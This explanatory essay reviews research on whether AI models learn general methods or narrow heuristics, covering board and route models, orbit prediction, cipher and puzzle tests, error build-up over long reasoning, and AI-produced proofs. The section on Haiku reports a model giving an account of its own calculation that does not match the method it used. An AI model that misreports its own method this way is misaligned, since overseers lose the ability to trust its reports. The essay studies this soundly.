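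What the model had learned about the board helped when it had more training data. The researchers trained transformers to predict which player had more discs. One already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. The probe therefore shows that the model doesn't readily use what it learned about the board when examples are scarce, but the model may still represent the board.

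The taxi model is another reason for caution, because it also stores intersections with the same legal turns close together but can tell nearly all of them apart. The grouping even helps the model, since confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if they allow the same turns. A model can therefore tend to group situations by the available moves and still have an accurate map.

### Orbits without Newton's law

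The best-known result from the 2025 study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

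When the researchers gave the model 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces in thousands of other systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One formula depended only on a single mass, through the cosine of a cosine. As a check, the researchers ran the program on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program recovered Newton's law every time.

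So the model had learned cues for continuing an orbit, but these did not help it calculate forces. The study could not identify the cues, because it tested only the model's predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that part of the problem came from how the model received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, and the model never fully learned their order. In its representation, a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds, so the model couldn't measure distances accurately enough to calculate a force that depends on them.

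Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on exact coordinates, with noise added to make the networks more robust. The method the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is perfect) and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes read the forces better than the dimensions. The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the path, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, while the network given two seems to calculate the force, as Newton did.

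Fitting an ellipse works for every undisturbed orbit around a single sun, so it is not a crude shortcut. The networks that used it made more accurate long-range predictions, because using many positions helps to average out errors. The rule suits that environment, but if something pushed the planet halfway through its orbit, the earlier positions would become misleading, and a network that relied on them should do worse than one that used only the last two. The researchers expect the force-based method to handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this, and their probes do not show that either network uses the quantities the probes read.

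Vafa's team also ran a small test with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. These were leading models in mid-2025, but the test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

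### Likely words and familiar questions

Language models learn to predict text, so they may rely on how likely an answer is as text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues tested this with tasks in which that likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was, which explains the strong performance at shifts of 13 mentioned earlier.

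A follow-up by the same team, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically for reasoning. The tasks included ciphers, Pig Latin and reversing a list of words. The new model did substantially better than earlier ones on many of the tests, but like the other five models tested, it was still more accurate when the right answer was a probable sequence of words.

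In ordinary writing, likelihood is a good cue to the right answer because a garbled word usually stands for a common one, but it misleads when the right answer is rare. These experiments show that likelihood affects the models' answers, but they did not examine the mechanism inside the models. The models might have a general decoding procedure that a preference for likely text overrides.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by researchers at Apple, changed the names and numbers in a well-known set of school maths problems. Many models scored lower than on the original problems, which suggests that they relied partly on having seen them. Scores fell much further when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as that some of the fruit in a problem was smaller than average. The models may have been relying on the fact that school problems rarely include an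 unnecessary number.

Critics argued that for most models, the drop in accuracy after changing names and numbers was small enough to be due to chance, and that some of the new numbers made the calculations harder. These objections do not explain the much larger effect of irrelevant remarks. But that effect might arise because a model assumes, as a pupil might, that the question's writer mentioned the small fruit for a reason.

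### How consistent are newer models?

The leading models of late 2026 rarely fail simple questions, but don't always answer them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

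Much of this drop would happen even if the errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that models use brittle rules. The best models also had at least one success in every group, so they did not lack the ability altogether.

Models also fail the exam's questions more often than they fail simple questions in general, because the researchers started each group from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries. They did this to find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

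Kelly and colleagues did not study which cues led to the mistakes. Some questions test whether a model can follow an instruction that goes against its usual way of answering, a conflict that a heuristic should handle badly. But 73% of wrong answers came from questions about what a picture shows. The experiments on sums, routes and likely words did not involve pictures, so they do not explain those errors. More reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text.

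### How well do the predictions hold up?

The best-supported prediction is that a rule keeps working as long as its cue remains valid. The carry rule does well with two numbers and gets worse as the next column determines fewer of the carries. The route model trained on random walks had learned from many detours, so even a 50% chance of a detour at each turn hardly affected it. The model trained on shortest paths had learned only from efficient routes, and a 1% chance of a detour caused many failures. However, researchers identified the route cues only after seeing the failures. The carry rule is better evidence because researchers used it to calculate error rates that they could compare with the models' results.

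Models also tend to fail where cues conflict. In the 2019 tests, shared words suggested one answer and grammar another. In the cipher tests, the right answer was not the most likely text. But researchers chose these inputs because they expected a conflict, so the results do not show what share of ordinary errors come from such conflicts. They also do not show that the models represent the two cues separately, as Leela does with safe play and look-ahead.

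There is less evidence about whether many independent cues protect a model. The taxi model tracks its position using its record of several earlier positions, which can help it recover from a brief mistake. But on long rides to distant destinations, the signal tends to stay weak for many turns, and the earlier positions then help less. This fits the idea that extra cues protect a model only if they fail separately, but nobody has measured how the taxi model's errors depend on the number of positions it can use.

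The taxi model also shows a limit of ecological rationality, which mostly assumes that a mind will carry out its rule correctly. The model had an accurate map and used it, so someone who knew only this would have expected it to handle long rides. Its errors came from interference between stored intersections, in situations that were very rare in training. Hasson and colleagues' idea of direct fit, which predicts failures where training examples are sparse, would have been a better guide to these errors, even though the network had learned the structure of the streets.

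## Does reasoning in written steps make a model's method more general?

The taxi model failed on long rides partly because it had to track its position in its activations, where the signal could weaken. If it had written down each intersection, it could have read its position from the text. Language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers now train them to do this at length. A model that works this way carries out part of its method in the text rather than in its layers.

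### More steps than layers

A model with 32 layers can perform only 32 layers of calculation before it produces a token. Attention carries information to later positions, but never back to a lower layer. Each token the model writes does go back in at the first layer, so if it writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, up to 32,000 layers of calculation can build on one another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. Their results depend on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n. They also assume standard conjectures in complexity theory.

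| Written steps | What a transformer of fixed depth can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot follow every automaton |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | Can follow every automaton |
| About n² | Can also tell whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The proof constructs a transformer that writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and looks back through its text to find what the machine has stored. This shows that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training will find them.

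A general algorithm can consist of steps that the network performs by memory or by heuristics. To add 4,836 and 7,159 in columns, for example, a model only has to add two digits and a carry at each step. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, so it could memorise them all. Longer sums mostly repeat these familiar steps, so the procedure would work for numbers of any length, provided that the model always finds the right digits and copies the carry correctly. Finding the right digits becomes harder as the text grows.

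### Errors over many steps

A long chain also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step is correct with probability p, errors are independent, and the model never corrects them, then all t steps are correct with probability pᵗ.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
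| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting every step right falls to s after about ln s / ln p steps. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

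Checking can have the same effect. If a model checks each step, corrects nine out of ten errors and never changes a correct step to a wrong one, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error then rises from 37% to 90%.

Real errors are not independent, though. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the models saw one word and had to add its number to a running total. Because the models were given all the facts and the plan, they could fail only in carrying out the plan. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

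One reason is that errors lead to more errors. When researchers put wrong answers into a model's earlier turns, it made more mistakes at turn 100. This happened even in very large models that were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were right. The cause may be that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing at each turn did not have this problem, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

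The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, could add no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These were leading models in September 2025, so the figures are not the limits of models in late 2026.

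### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models lack general methods. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 disks and 1,023 for 10. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

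The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around 8 disks. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help.

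Checking did not always help either. In one attempt at River Crossing with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected legal moves as illegal, then failed to detect a move that broke the rules.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the Apple team counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also estimated that listing every move for Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks would exceed the 64,000 tokens that some models could write, and pointed out that models sometimes stopped early to avoid a long answer. When asked instead for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

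The objection about unsolvable puzzles was right, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed those cases. The output limit explains much less of the models' failures. In a revised version of their paper, the team points out that with 8 disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves, long before reaching the limit. The programs the models wrote show that they could state a general procedure, which they may have memorised from the web, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

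Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles. Even when they asked for only a few moves at a time, the model began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three.

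The larger puzzle is easier because a simple rule solves it without separating any actor from their agent: take two pairs across, send one pair back with the boat, and repeat. No such rule works with the boat for three, so a model has to search for a solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that what a model can learn also depends on how many moves are available at each step and how local their effects are.

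### Why accuracy can fall so suddenly

A sudden collapse may look like the point where a model's method stops working, but small errors can produce one too. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that attention gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens. The resulting errors build up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length c is

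1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. The table compares this with a constant chance of error at each step, with both set to give 50% at length 100.

| Length | Constant chance of error | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. One task was a Tower of Hanoi with shuffled labels, in which the prompt included exact instructions for finding the disk for each move. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the formula fitted the decline well. This supports the view, shared by Sinha and colleagues, that the models fail at executing a plan rather than at finding one. The evidence is indirect, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and the researchers did not examine the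 models' activations.

The theory suggests another reason written steps help. When a model writes a digit, it has to choose one of ten. That choice discards small errors in the vector behind it, so the next step starts from an exact digit.

The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro adding long numbers. The model's errors varied erratically as the numbers grew longer. When the prompt made it work digit by digit, the formula fitted again. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model normally switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers. If so, a model that reasons in writing can have a general algorithm and still not use it consistently.

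We have less evidence from newer models on these puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on block-stacking puzzles and still did well when the puzzles were disguised. Summaries of its reasoning suggested that it worked down through each stack to find which blocks were in the way. This is some evidence of a general search procedure, but that evidence relies partly on the model's own text.

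### Haiku's explanation of its own addition

A model's text can describe a method that the model did not use. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Haiku's circuit had instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit.

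Haiku probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying, so it learned to give that explanation when asked. It learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and nothing required its explanation to match its method. A model's reports on its own calculations therefore need checking against the circuit, though this case does not show that models can never report on them accurately.

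Haiku also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Steps written before an answer can affect it, because the model can read them as it continues. If Haiku first wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then used that 1 to find the tens digit, it really would be carrying, even if it found 15 in its usual way. Researchers can test this by changing the written 1 to a 0 and checking whether the tens digit changes.

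Models do not always depend on their written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that the difficulty of the task affects whether they do. It cites research in which models followed the written steps while also taking a shortcut to the answer, and the two paths met in later layers. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes written tokens as a kind of external memory, but reports that models can solve some complex problems while writing only dots. The dots, like the filler numbers in Greenblatt's multi-hop tests, don't show what method the model used.

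### Inside reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length does not seem to deepen its calculation at each token. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models make effective use of about as many layers as their base models, and their gains come from writing longer texts. Base models also already contain directions in their activations for behaviours such as backtracking (giving up one approach to try another). Reasoning training appears mainly to teach them when to use these behaviours.

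On this account, a reasoning model could still add small numbers with a bag of heuristics while following a more general procedure in its text. But the survey draws on separate studies of particular behaviours, and nobody has traced a complete procedure of this kind through a long solution. One obstacle is that full circuit tracing of long written reasoning takes a great deal of computation, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes.

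### What AI proofs show about generality

Mathematical results from 2026 show how far models can now go beyond familiar problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

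In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The model could not have memorised the solutions, because nobody had found them before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for single examples that disprove conjectures.

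Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If every token had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the result, a run of a million tokens would practically never succeed. So most errors must do no lasting harm, because the model notices them or abandons the approach that contains them. Mathematics suits this way of working, since a wrong idea wastes only time and a proof can be checked line by line. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

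A system of this kind can be reliable even if every idea in it comes from a heuristic. If a model's guesses about the next step are right only one time in ten, but a checker rejects all the wrong ones, the proofs that survive are always correct. The checker can't guarantee that the model will find a proof, however, and OpenAI's model produced results for about 9% of the problems it tried. That falls short of a general algorithm for mathematics, though Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle every mathematical statement.

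These results are strong evidence that models can combine steps in new ways far from their training examples, but weak evidence about how models choose those steps. A model could find the same proof using a few general strategies or a huge number of narrow rules about which technique suits which kind of problem. Success at research mathematics also does not carry over evenly to other tasks, since the best models still answer some easy questions inconsistently.

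A finished proof leaves out most of the search that led to it. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. Even complete records would contain only what the model wrote. Researchers would still have to test which steps the model relied on and examine its activations to learn how it chose them.
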